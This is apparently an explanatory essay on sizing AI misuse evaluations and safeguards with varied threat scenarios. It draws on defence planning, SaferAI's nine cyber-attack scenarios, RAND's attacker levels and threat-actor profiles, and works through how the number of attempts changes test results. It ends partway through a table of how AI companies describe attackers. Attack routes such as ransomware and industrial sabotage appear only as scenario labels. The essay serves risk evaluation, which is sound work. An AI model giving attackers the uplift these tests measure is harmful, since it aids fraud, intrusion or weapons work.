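# Using varied threat scenarios to size safety evaluations and safeguards against AI misuse

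## What it means to size a safety effort from scenarios

AI companies and the governments that oversee them have to decide how much effort to put into preventing misuse. Misuse includes fraud, breaking into computer networks and getting help with making a biological or chemical weapon, and it could come from anyone from a teenager working alone to a state intelligence service. Money, expert staff and time before a product's release are limited, so developers and governments can't test for everything, and they don't know which attack will come.

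Scenario-based sizing is one way to decide how much testing and protection is enough. Planners write a set of hypothetical attacks, vary the details, work out what it would take to deal with each one, and use the results to decide how much of each test or protection to provide. Military planners developed the method, emergency planners adapted it, and AI developers and governments now use it, often only in part.

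A scenario here describes how a particular person or group, called the threat actor, tries to cause a particular harm by a particular route. Its parameters are the details planners can change, such as the actor's skill, the target or the warning time. A point scenario gives every parameter a single value. The scenario space contains all the point scenarios that plausible parameter values can produce, and it grows quickly as planners add parameters. Six parameters with three possible values each produce 729 point scenarios.

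Getting from a scenario space to a budget takes six steps. The example in the right-hand column is invented and much simpler than any real case.

| Step | What planners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | List the details that could change the answer | Attacker's skill, type of harm, time available |
| Scenario set | Choose a manageable number of combinations | A novice fraudster, a gang attacking a hospital's network, a trained chemist |
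| Tasks | Work out what the defender must be able to do in each | Notice the activity, judge the danger, cut off access |
| Requirements | Separate what all the scenarios need from what one needs | All three need a way to close accounts; only the chemist's case needs reviewers who know chemistry |
| Quantities | Set numbers, speeds and standards | Enough reviewers to answer an alert within an hour |
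| Cost | Price the list, then trade items until it fits the budget | A second chemist on call, or better account monitoring |

In this example, closing accounts is a shared requirement, meaning one needed in all or nearly all of the scenarios. Chemistry review is a threat-specific requirement, because it is needed in only one scenario or family of scenarios, and a team kept on call to provide it is a specialised capability. People tend to skip the last two steps, but without them the exercise produces a list of worries that nobody can use to set a budget.

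Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, took a military case as far as numbers. Davis is an analyst at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and his case was an invading army that defenders must halt with air and missile strikes alone before it has advanced 100 kilometres. He gave two values to each of five quantities:

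- the army's speed (35 or 70 kilometres a day)
- the number of armoured vehicles the defenders must destroy before it stops (1,000 or 3,000)
- the delay before strikes can begin, because of enemy air defences (one day or five)
- the vehicles each aircraft destroys per day (four or eight)
- the aircraft, or their equivalent in missiles, available on the first day (100 or 200)

That makes 32 cases, and the defenders reach the goal only when several conditions are favourable at once. With a five-day delay, even the slower army covers 175 kilometres before the first strike, so no number of aircraft can meet the 100-kilometre goal. The planner has to shorten the delay instead. A planner who looked only at cases with a one-day delay would miss this.

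### From one expected war to many possible ones

For about forty years the Pentagon planned from one or two fixed cases, an approach defence writers call threat-based planning. Starting with Robert McNamara, who became Defense Secretary in 1961, planners sized US forces against a "bounding" threat, one demanding enough that forces able to meet it should also cope with lesser ones. Davis accepts that this shortcut worked reasonably well while the threat was the Soviet Union, which challenged the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet threat with scenarios for two regional wars, an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of the South. Each scenario had a named enemy, fixed warning times and a fixed list of forces.

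The Department of Defense officially declared that it would move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), the strategy review it sends to Congress every four years. It would plan around how an adversary might fight more than who the adversary might be or where the war might happen. The report is dated 30 September 2001, but officials had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September.

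Davis had been working towards the same idea through the 1990s, and most writers cite his definition. He defines capabilities-based planning as preparing for an uncertain future by building abilities "suitable for a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances", inside an economic framework that forces choices. That framework rules out preparing for everything that might conceivably happen. Davis later asked, in *Rethinking Defense Planning* (2007), what sort of planning could fail to fit so obvious a definition. He answered that most organisations find it much easier to obscure uncertainty than to plan for it. Strong-willed people are sure they can see the trend, and a manager who admits to holding a reserve is likely to lose it to budget cutters.

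Davis's chief complaint about point scenarios is that they lead planners to overlook all other circumstances. A war in Korea or the Persian Gulf could have started with long warning or none, and with allies who offered bases or were too frightened to. These details often mattered more than who the enemy was, but Pentagon planners believed the two scenarios covered the possibilities because they were set on different continents and involved different styles of warfare. Making the scenario frightening did not help, because planners who thought they were assuming the worst were still making optimistic assumptions about everything they had not chosen to stress. Davis points out, for example, that a scenario with a very large enemy army is easy in another respect, because an army of that size gives itself away while it prepares.

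Davis (2012) illustrates the consequence with two imaginary strategies that are both likely to succeed in the standard case. When he varies two uncertain factors, one strategy still works, or at least has a chance of working, across a much larger range of combinations than the other. A planner who tests only the standard case cannot see this difference and will presumably pick the cheaper strategy.

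The other complaint is that fixed scenarios tend to confirm the programmes an organisation already has. Davis's own account of the 1990s provides some evidence. Planners assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than seemed likely to exist, and the standard scenarios hid the finding that adding a division or air wing mattered less to the outcome than having forces ready to act in the first days. *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario*, a Perry World House essay on planning for competition with China, argues more directly that relying on any one scenario can lead planners to fix on assumptions that suit the individual armed services or leave out the hardest problems, such as keeping forces supplied under attack.

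### Three levels of uncertainty

Widening the set of scenarios helps only if one of them resembles what actually happens. In *Expanded Capability Portfolios to Steer Force Development under Strategic Uncertainty*, a paper based on work for the Bulgarian defence ministry, Tagarev and Ivanova distinguish three levels of planning by how much uncertainty planners face.

At Level I, planners derive their requirements from a single dominant scenario, as in threat-based planning. At Level II, they choose a set of scenarios and look for a mix of capabilities that can handle all of them at reasonable cost. Most of what people call capabilities-based planning is done at this level. At Level III, the set itself may become irrelevant before the plan ends, for example because of a new kind of threat, a disruptive technology, or a budget collapse. This is close to what Davis calls deep uncertainty, in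 which planners do not know with confidence how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

For Level III, Tagarev and Ivanova propose writing several alternative futures, each with its own set of scenarios, and working out a development plan for each. Some early investments will appear in every plan, and those are worth making whichever future arrives. For a capability that only an unexpected future would require, they propose keeping enough of it that building up to full strength takes no longer than the warning time. If a threat would give two years' warning and the full capability takes five years to build from nothing, planners have to maintain enough today to cut the five years to two, or else fund earlier warning. If the capability takes only one year to build, they can hold none of it and watch for signs of the threat.

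### The charge that it justifies anything

Critics of the 2001 policy thought it let the Pentagon buy whatever it liked. In USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), Colonel Michael Pietrucha argued that once planners stop naming an enemy, any weapon that might be useful under some theoretical conditions counts as a good one. His example is a short-range stealth fighter, whose value depends on geography that planners have no reason to consider without a particular adversary in mind. It could have been a very good idea in the Europe of 1990, which had many hardened airfields. It is a poor one against China, because the distances are enormous and Okinawa is the only viable base for such aircraft, so range and payload matter far more than stealth.

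Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019), in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, found much the same weakness from a more neutral position. The approach doesn't require anyone to link a capability to a particular conflict, so interested parties can use it to defend the forces they already have, and requirements grow. Reformers had criticised fixed scenarios for the same fault of protecting existing programmes. Leaders also struggle to explain the resulting budget. General James Mattis worried that the Pentagon had perhaps given up some public support when it gave up specific threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). By then Defense Secretary Robert Gates had gone back to heavy use of scenarios about particular countries.

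Defenders reply that the critics misrepresent the idea. Kathleen Hicks (2017), in *Bad Idea*, calls the dispute false, arguing that both approaches depend on assessing threats and differ in the range of threats they examine. She blames much of the confusion on the 2001 review, which described the idea extraordinarily badly. The old scenarios also failed to match events. The United States invaded Iraq, whereas the scenarios had cast Iraq as the invader, and when Hicks wrote, North Korea had still not invaded the South. Davis had also anticipated the complaint, writing that no one seriously proposes spending nearly $400 billion a year as insurance against the abstract possibility of some threat, somewhere.

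The reply answers the claim that capabilities-based planners ignore enemies, but it is weaker on the question of money. The definition requires planners to make choices without giving them a way to do so. Davis concedes that there is no rigorous method for trading one mission against another, so senior officials have to use judgement, informed by the costs and effects. Pietrucha's fighter is a better argument for varied scenarios than against them, because comparing the European and Pacific cases, with distance and airfields among the parameters, quickly reveals the aircraft's weakness. His real objection is to planning without concrete scenarios, and he seems to be right about that. Mazarr and colleagues report that working planners mix the two approaches, since a list of desired capabilities means little without some idea of the likely demands.

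Planning from concrete scenarios can stall when planners cannot agree on which ones to use. *Building a Contingency Menu* (Goss 2005) describes exercises that the Defense Department ran in 2002 to define its duties in protecting US territory. The participants could not agree which attacks were likely, so they settled on nine very broad ones, such as "attack on a port", and added many variations. They then made little progress because they kept arguing about the scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security later issued a standard set, the 15 National Planning Scenarios, but city planners objected that no two cities are alike. Goss proposed planning around what a threat could do rather than who it is.

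### Why AI misuse poses the same problem

That rewording suits AI developers well because they usually cannot tell who is using their models. Unlike a conventional weapon, which has a limited set of uses and users, a general-purpose model answers questions on nearly any subject for anyone with access. The same model could help a fraudster write convincing letters, an intruder look for a flaw in a network, and a would-be poisoner with chemistry. A developer who releases such a model supplies many threat actors and opens many routes to harm at once, while also serving far more honest customers.

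Developers mainly need to size capability evaluations and safeguards. A capability evaluation tests for model abilities that would matter to a threat actor. A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (programs that flag dangerous exchanges), checking identities or banning accounts. Many companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Some also state a risk threshold, the level of expected harm above which they will not release a model.

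A model's abilities alone are not enough to size safety evaluations or safeguards, since some attackers would succeed without the model. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using AI. If a type of attacker would succeed once in a thousand attempts unaided and three times in a thousand with the model, the baseline is one in a thousand and the uplift is two in a thousand. Researchers can look for such differences with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with similar people who do not.

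Davis's warning about worst cases applies here too. A safety effort planned only against the most skilled attacker may miss risks from less skilled ones. An expert team may gain little from a model because it already knows most of what the model could tell it, while a novice may gain a great deal and still fail at a step that needs hands-on skill. A test built around the expert would measure help with the most advanced parts of the subject, and could miss the patient, basic troubleshooting that would give the novice uplift.

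Developers also have less time than defence ministries to get the scenarios right. A ministry may plan ten or twenty years ahead, but a leading AI company can release several models in a year, and any of them may change what a given attacker could do. The kind of change that Tagarev and Ivanova reserve for their third level can therefore happen before a developer has finished putting in place the safeguards for the previous set of scenarios.

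## Choosing which details to vary and which scenarios to keep

Davis calls a scenario "name-level" if it is defined only enough to indicate the broad nature of the conflict. "Iraq invades Kuwait" is an example. Defence planners could start arguing about it, but it leaves out most of what would decide the war. Davis's own list for American forces sent overseas has fifteen such scenarios, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, air strikes on terrorist groups and a campaign against Latin American drug lords. He thinks such a list is good for broadening the imagination but not much use for analysis.

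The next step is to turn the conflict's name into parameters. Davis imagines setting up a war game or simulation of the conflict and asks what inputs it would need. He sorts the inputs into six categories, with the criteria for success as a possible seventh, and calls the resulting scenario space for that one conflict a design space. The right-hand column below gives two invented values per category for the Iraqi case.

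| Category | What it covers | Two possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military context | How the war began, who is allied with whom, warning, forces already in the region | Weeks of warning, or days |
| Objectives and strategies | Each side's aims and how it pursues them | Iraq ignores its neighbours, or threatens any that lend bases |
| Forces | Size, type and nominal capability | A smaller or a larger invading army |
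| Force effectiveness | Training, morale, cohesion | Motivated troops, or demoralised ones |
| Environment | Terrain, weather | Clear skies, or poor visibility |
| Other model assumptions | Speed of movement, how weapons perform in real combat | Weapons work as tested, or much worse |
| Criteria for success | What counts as winning | An early halt, or an eventual one |

Two values in each category give 128 cases, made up of 64 different wars, each judged in two ways. Three values give 2,187. The actual number of possible cases is higher still, because most of the categories contain several parameters.

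By Davis's account, the Pentagon had widened its list of named scenarios well before September 2001 but had made little progress in building a design space for each one. There were inventive war games about new threats, but the big routine studies kept using point scenarios defined in extraordinary detail because nobody demanded anything else.

The categories are only a prompt, and planners still have to decide which details matter for their question. *Making the most of scenarios through study-specific characterisation* (Mathieson, Grenham and Miller, 1996) describes a British defence method for choosing these details for each study, so that an analyst can judge which scenarios suit the study and how well a set covers the issues it raises. *Applying a framework for defining emergency management scenarios* presents a Canadian scheme for describing every scenario by the same dimensions, such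 as its risks, triggers and time horizon. When its developers catalogued a representative set this way, they could see how differently specialists in chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats had been writing their scenarios. Without a common description, planners would find it hard to tell whether two scenarios are nearly the same or whether the set misses a large part of the range of possible scenarios.

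### Cutting the set down

If a simple model can calculate the result of each case, a computer can run them all and planners do not need to drop any, as with Davis's 32 cases of halting an army. Planners have to choose which scenarios to keep when each one needs a panel of experts, a live exercise or weeks of research.

The obvious first step is to remove combinations that make no sense. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (2005) deals with studies in which experts rate how well the values of different factors fit together. It proposes faster ways of picking a small set from all possible combinations, one of which uses the distance between scenarios.

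The experts can be wrong about which details fit together. In the Iraqi case, they would probably reject a very large army combined with a few days' warning, because the army's preparations should give it away earlier. But Davis includes deception that leaves little usable warning among the strategies an enemy might choose, so the experts would have excluded one of the cases most worth studying.

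Planners can also group similar scenarios and keep one from each group. This works when scenarios that look alike also place similar demands on the defender, which is not always true. A counterexample comes from missile defence, where analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were choosing scenarios for a different purpose, to find those that stressed the defence.

Engler, Holub and Moskowitz (2002), in *A Scenario Selection Methodology Supporting Performance Analysis of Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, wanted to compare rules for deciding which ship or battery should fire at which incoming missile. They call a scenario "stressing" if the defence performs near or outside its specified limits. Many scenarios are useless for comparing the rules, either because only one ship can reach each missile, which leaves nothing to decide, or because every ship can reach every missile,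 so almost any decision will do.

The useful cases lie in between. Suppose one ship can reach only the first of two missiles, a second ship can reach both, and each ship can deal with one missile at a time. If the rules let whichever ship can fire first do so and then tell the others, the second ship may fire at the first missile, and nobody fires at the other before it gets through. The ships can avoid this by comparing their options before firing.

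To find such cases, the analyst looks at the environment and the capabilities of the attacker and defender, and goes through a checklist twice. The first time, the analyst drops any scenario that fails a minimum condition. This removes scenarios with unlikely theatres (the paper's example is Chile attacking Antarctica), ships in water too shallow for them, or raids with fewer missiles than the written requirement specifies. The second time, the analyst scores the remaining scenarios on measures such as how many missiles only one ship can reach. If none is good enough, the analyst tries variants, relaxes the criteria or writes new scenarios.

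Engler and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical raids. Each has ten missiles, five launch sites, two targets and three defending ships, and they differ only in where one missile is aimed. The raids look nearly the same on the first pass. On the second, the changed aimpoint lets one ship engage an additional missile, which leaves fewer missiles that only one ship can reach. The analysts therefore prefer the original raid, since it is more likely to expose differences between the firing rules. A planner who grouped scenarios by resemblance would have treated the two raids as the same and might have kept the less useful one.

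This method normally requires each missile in a scenario to be within reach of at least one defender, because otherwise the defending force is too small, badly placed or not capable enough. That requirement makes sense for comparing firing rules within a given force, but planners deciding how large the force should be need to see those failures. They also need a separate stressing case for each capability they care about, since no single case is hard in every respect.

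The last approach is to take a designed sample. In an orthogonal array, planners choose cases so that each value of one parameter appears equally often with each value of every other. Three details of the Iraqi case, with two values each, make eight combinations, and these four form an orthogonal array:

| Case | Warning | Allied bases | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Closed | Clear |
| 2 | Short | Open | Poor |
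| 3 | Long | Closed | Poor |
| 4 | Long | Open | Clear |

The two short-warning cases include one with clear weather and one with poor weather, and so do the two long-warning cases. If the defenders do worse on average with short warning, the weather alone cannot be the reason. The share of possible cases needed falls as the number of parameters grows. For seven parameters with two values each, eight well-chosen cases out of 128 cover every pair of values.

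However, the worst combination, with short warning, closed bases and poor weather, never appears in the table. The array guarantees that every pair of values appears, but not every combination of three. This is a serious weakness for a problem like Davis's invading army, where the defenders succeed only when several conditions are favourable together. If success requires particular values for four of the five parameters, only two of the 32 cases have them, and a sample of eight may contain neither. Discarding implausible combinations also upsets the balance the array depends on.

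Designed samples do have one clear advantage, because planners can calculate what they lose by using a smaller set, while experts who discard scenarios by judgement have no comparable figure. IDA, a US defence research institute, gives an example of this calculation for a hypothetical computer system with 15 subsystems and 120 combinations of subsystem and attack posture. Carrying out 45 assessments gives a 68 per cent chance of detecting a real vulnerability, and raising that to 80 per cent takes 65.

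### Nine scenarios for AI-assisted cyber attacks

The most detailed set for AI misuse comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. To estimate how much AI adds to the economic damage from cyber attacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered five dimensions in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*: the attacker, the target, the attack route, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They kept the first three, reasoning that the target can specify the level of defence, and the attacker and route together indicate the intent.

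For attackers they used RAND's operational capacity scale, which has five levels, from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For targets they took the American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors and merged them into four groups, according to how attackers could get in, what they would want and what disruption would do:

- financially attractive and data-rich targets, such as banks, hospitals and IT companies
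- targets of espionage and state interest, such as defence firms and government offices
- critical infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, such as energy and water
- logistics and national mobility, meaning transport and emergency services

Five attacker levels and four target groups make 20 pairs, before attack routes are added. For routes, the researchers started from a list of seven attack types seen in real attempts to use AI. They found that an entry such as phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) describes only one step of an attack, so they worked with cybersecurity experts to define longer sequences that end in harm. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), puts the number of possible combinations at 560. This matches five attacker levels multiplied by the 16 sectors on the American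 list and seven attack types. Using four target groups instead of 16 sectors reduces the total to 140.

The researchers used four principles to narrow the list to a workable number. First, they favoured attacks that are common in historical data, such as ransomware against companies. Second, they removed combinations they thought unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which amateurs generally cannot do. Third, they required expected uplift, meaning that AI should noticeably raise the chance of success, the number of attacks or the attacker's ability to take on better-defended targets. Fourth, they removed near-duplicates. They revised the list several times with four cybersecurity experts and ended with nine scenarios.

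| No. | Scenario | Attacker | Target | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Financial and data-rich | Deceptive messages, including fake business emails |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Financial and data-rich | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| 3 | Initial access broker | OC2 | Financial and data-rich | Phishing, then software that steals passwords |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Financial and data-rich | Flooding a service with traffic |
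| 5 | Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Financial and data-rich | Flaw in a public-facing application, then double extortion |
| 6 | Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Financial and data-rich | Same as scenario 5 |
| 7 | Sabotage, small facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | From the office network into industrial controls |
| 8 | Sabotage, large facility | OC4 | Critical infrastructure | Same as scenario 7 |
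| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Espionage and state interest | Malware that changes its form, then data theft |

An initial access broker breaks into systems and sells the stolen logins to other criminals. In double extortion, the attacker both encrypts the victim's data and threatens to publish a stolen copy.

The nine scenarios cover only five of the 20 pairs of attacker and target group. Six concern the financial and data-rich group, and none concerns transport or emergency services. Each attacker level appears with only one target group, so an OC3 scenario and an OC4 scenario differ in target and route as well as attacker. Murray and colleagues found no strong correlation between the attacker's level and the uplift from AI, and they suggest that differences in targets and routes may be part of the reason. A set built this way cannot show whether they are. An orthogonal array could separate the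 effects of attacker, target and route much better, but it would bring back unrealistic combinations such as an amateur sabotaging a power station.

Some of the scenarios also overlap. The broker in scenario 3 causes limited harm directly, and most of the damage comes when a buyer uses the stolen logins. The researchers assumed the buyer would launch a ransomware attack, though a real buyer might do something else. They suggest linking the broker's scenario to others, such as scenario 5, in future work. Until someone does, adding up the damage across the nine scenarios risks counting some of it twice.

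### What the paired scenarios can show

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the target, as do scenarios 7 and 8. Attacker level, target group and route stay the same within each pair. The researchers paired them to test whether AI lowers the barrier to entry, so that attackers who used to go after small victims can move up to larger and better-defended ones. If AI increases attacks on large companies more than attacks on small ones, the difference in size should account for it. But a large company usually also has stronger defences and more money to pay a ransom, so the pairs cannot separate the effects of headcount, defences and money.

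The two ransomware scenarios gave no clear sign that attackers would move to larger targets. With better AI, the estimated number of attackers targeting small companies grew while the number targeting large companies hardly changed, and successful attacks rose much more against small companies. The two infrastructure scenarios gave mixed results. The number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, especially when the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every task in their benchmarks, but successful attacks increased less against large facilities.

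Comparing scenarios requires reliable estimates as well as constant details. Human experts estimated the uplift only for scenario 5, and language models playing experts estimated it for the others. In scenario 6, the models often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline figures had, which pulled down the averages. Some of the apparent difference between small and large companies may therefore come from how the models estimate. Repeating scenario 6 with human experts would be a good check, though Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

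### Choosing by past attacks

Choosing scenarios by historical prevalence is sensible when past attacks are a good guide to future ones. Common attacks already do a lot of damage, and better data on them makes the baseline easier to estimate. The rule is less suitable for studying what a new technology changes, because an AI model might let people carry out attacks they could never have managed before, and there would be no record of such attacks. Seeve, in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, warns that simply extrapolating from historical data can encourage organisations to play down uncertainty and leave them vulnerable to unprecedented events.

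The realism rule adds to the problem because it judges scenarios by what attackers can do without AI, which excludes some of the cases where AI would matter most. For example, the researchers left out amateurs attacking critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't do this today. But if AI gave them this ability, the increase in risk could be among the largest in the scenario space. The rule about expected uplift has a similar flaw, since it requires researchers to guess the answer before the study begins. If they drop a scenario because they expect no uplift, they can't learn from the study whether they were wrong. They can also expect uplift where there is none. For two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of the time than without it.

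Another reason to leave out attacks that have never happened is practical. The study expresses uplift as a multiple of the baseline, and the baseline for these attacks is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Experts would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts with no record to start from, which is a different task from estimating how much an existing number will rise. The researchers say their approach will not work at all for threats that nobody has thought of yet.

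To make room for new threats, the methodology paper recommends including a few novel elements and asking which previously impossible scenarios AI could make possible, such as more attacks on electrical grids or the banking system. The cyber study's four principles do not include novelty, although its expected-uplift rule counts the ability to take on better-defended targets. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues admit that their selection is biased towards historically common scenarios and could miss others, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine). They argue that this bias may be justified over the next 12 months because new kinds of attack will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk.

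This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but it assumes that attackers will be slow to find new uses for AI and that rare attacks contribute little to the total risk. The only support in the papers for the first assumption is the researchers' judgement. The second could be wrong because an unlikely new attack could still account for much of the expected damage if it were severe enough, and the researchers acknowledge that their method probably underestimates extreme losses. Even a small share of the risk can matter for sizing, because a new attack may require a test or safeguard that none of the nine familiar scenarios does. Both papers date from 2025, so the 12 months they cover are over or nearly over.

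## Describing the attacker and matching the test to it

The size of a test depends mostly on the attacker in the scenario, and its subject mostly on the target and route. Assuming a particular attacker also means assuming how many people should take part in the test, what they should already know, and how much time, how much money and how many attempts they should get. If the attacker changes from a student to an intelligence service, all of these change, even if the model and the harm stay the same.

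The starting point for measuring uplift also depends on the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's expertise and resources to a ladder that already has some of its rungs. AI can add some of the missing ones. If one company measures uplift for students and another for professionals, their figures have different starting points and aren't usefully comparable.

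### RAND's five levels

The nine cyber scenarios describe their attackers using RAND's operational capacity scale. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study of how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions unchanged. The scale's figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

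| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own cyber infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
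| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND sizes defences by matching each attacker level to a security level that should stop most operations of that kind. The study recommends two independent layers of security against OC3 attackers, four against OC4 and eight against OC5, although it concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest security level.

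The scale conveniently combines skill, staff, money, time and access into a single ranking, in which each level can do everything the levels below it can. This makes it awkward for attackers who are strong in one respect and weak in another, such as a rich amateur or an expert with no money. Company insiders are also hard to place. RAND put them in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though an insider has much less money and much better access. That grouping makes sense for someone buying defences, but a test would have to give an insider and a syndicate quite different tools.

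Low-level attackers can still do harm. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, since these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

People who borrow the scale also tend to alter it. Murray and colleagues describe their OC2 attackers as one to three people, where RAND has one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a model argument that an AI system cannot help with serious cyber attacks, equates its non-technical novice with OC1 but allows several weeks for the operation instead of several days. One test labelled OC1 could therefore run several times as long as another.

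### Six attributes in place of one scale

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, splits the single scale into six attributes. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a profile specifies one tier or a range for each. That allows 12,500 different profiles, so it is easy to describe, for example, an expert with no money and plenty of time.

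| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Effort spent drawing out the model's ability |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the subject | Hints supplied, participants' training |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people sharing all the work | An institution of 100 or more | Team size, division of work, number of sessions |
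| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available tools | Large permanent facilities | Software, equipment and computing provided |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Budget, number of attempts |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Length of the test, number of attempts |

How hard a company tries to draw out a model's abilities matters, because testing with ordinary prompts shows only what a casual user could get. An attacker who can retrain the model may get much more. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer can't monitor their use or take them back.

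Testers can give the model hints to account for what the attacker already knows. Suppose a task has ten steps and the assumed attacker can do the first six unaided. If the model gets stuck on step two, a test that starts from step one records a failure, even though this attacker wouldn't need help with that step. Testers can instead supply the first six steps and see whether the model helps with the other four. If they supply steps the attacker couldn't do unaided, they will overestimate the danger.

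A test's funding and length affect its results as well as the number of participants. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when given a larger budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A cheap test can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker would achieve. A short test can too, if participants spend most of their time learning how the test environment works.

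Zhang works through two profiles that a phrase such as "moderately capable" would cover equally well:

- a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory and almost no money
- a criminal gang of five with moderate funds, some skill with AI and rented infrastructure, who want to be paid within a week

The microbiologist already has the knowledge, so the test participants should have doctorates, and the test should measure whether the model helps them plan. The gang knows little about its targets, so Zhang would test whether the model fills those gaps, using several connected sessions to reflect a group working together.

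The examples also show that the tiers are hard to apply. Zhang places the microbiologist in the second tier for technical sophistication, which requires running one's own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer products, which fits the lowest tier. Zhang also puts the gang's rented infrastructure in a tier meant for attackers who own and control theirs. If the designer of the tiers has this much trouble applying them, two companies could easily give the same attacker different profiles. Asking several people to profile the same attackers independently would show how much they disagree.

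### How many tries the attacker gets

Whether testers should judge a model on five attempts or on 100 is one of the questions that Zhang thinks current frameworks leave open. The choice can settle the result by itself. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

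1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time per try, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

Suppose a company will not release a model if the assumed attacker would succeed at least half the time. The same model passes if the attacker has five tries and fails if the attacker has 100, with the result changing at 35 tries.

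The attacker's budget helps determine the number of tries. If each try cost $100, an OC1 attacker who spent the entire $1,000 budget would get ten tries and an 18 per cent chance of success, while an OC2 attacker with $10,000 would get 100 tries and an 87 per cent chance. If the price fell to $10, the OC1 attacker could afford 100 tries too. A company that defines its attacker by budget therefore has to redo this calculation whenever its model gets cheaper to run.

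Testers don't need to try as often as every attacker they worry about, because they can estimate *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, and use it to calculate the chance of success over more tries. But they need enough tries to detect a small *p*. If a model has a 2 per cent success rate, all five tries in a five-try test will fail about 90 per cent of the time. Even 100 failures in a row are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed at least once.

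Tries are often not independent, and then the formula can overstate the danger. For example, a model that always solves one task out of 50 and never solves the other 49 also has an average success rate of 2 per cent. But an attacker who makes 100 tries at every task will still solve only one. Testers can avoid this mistake by reporting results for each task as well as the average.

The attacker also has to recognise which try worked. Someone looking for a flaw in their own copy of a program can often check an idea within minutes, while someone following laboratory advice may need weeks, and more materials, to find out that it was wrong. Failed attempts on a live target can also alert the defenders. The same attacker may therefore be able to make a hundred tries at one kind of attack but not at another.

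The same arithmetic applies to a group of attackers. Twenty people with five tries each make 100 tries in total, so the chance that at least one succeeds is again 86.7 per cent if the tries are independent. RAND gives a similar warning about its estimates of which attacks each level could carry out, because they describe a single operation. A developer who finds that one novice has a low chance of success still needs to know how many novices there are.

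### What companies publish about attackers

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the frontier safety frameworks that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. The survey covered cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the descriptions would be enough to start designing a test, but many would not.

| Company | Harm | Attacker described |
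|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cyber | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Amazon | Cyber | Someone moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level understanding |
| Microsoft | Weapons | An expert with a related doctorate, or someone with a science or engineering education |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
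| Meta | Weapons | "A group with extensive resources", among others |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | Both | None |

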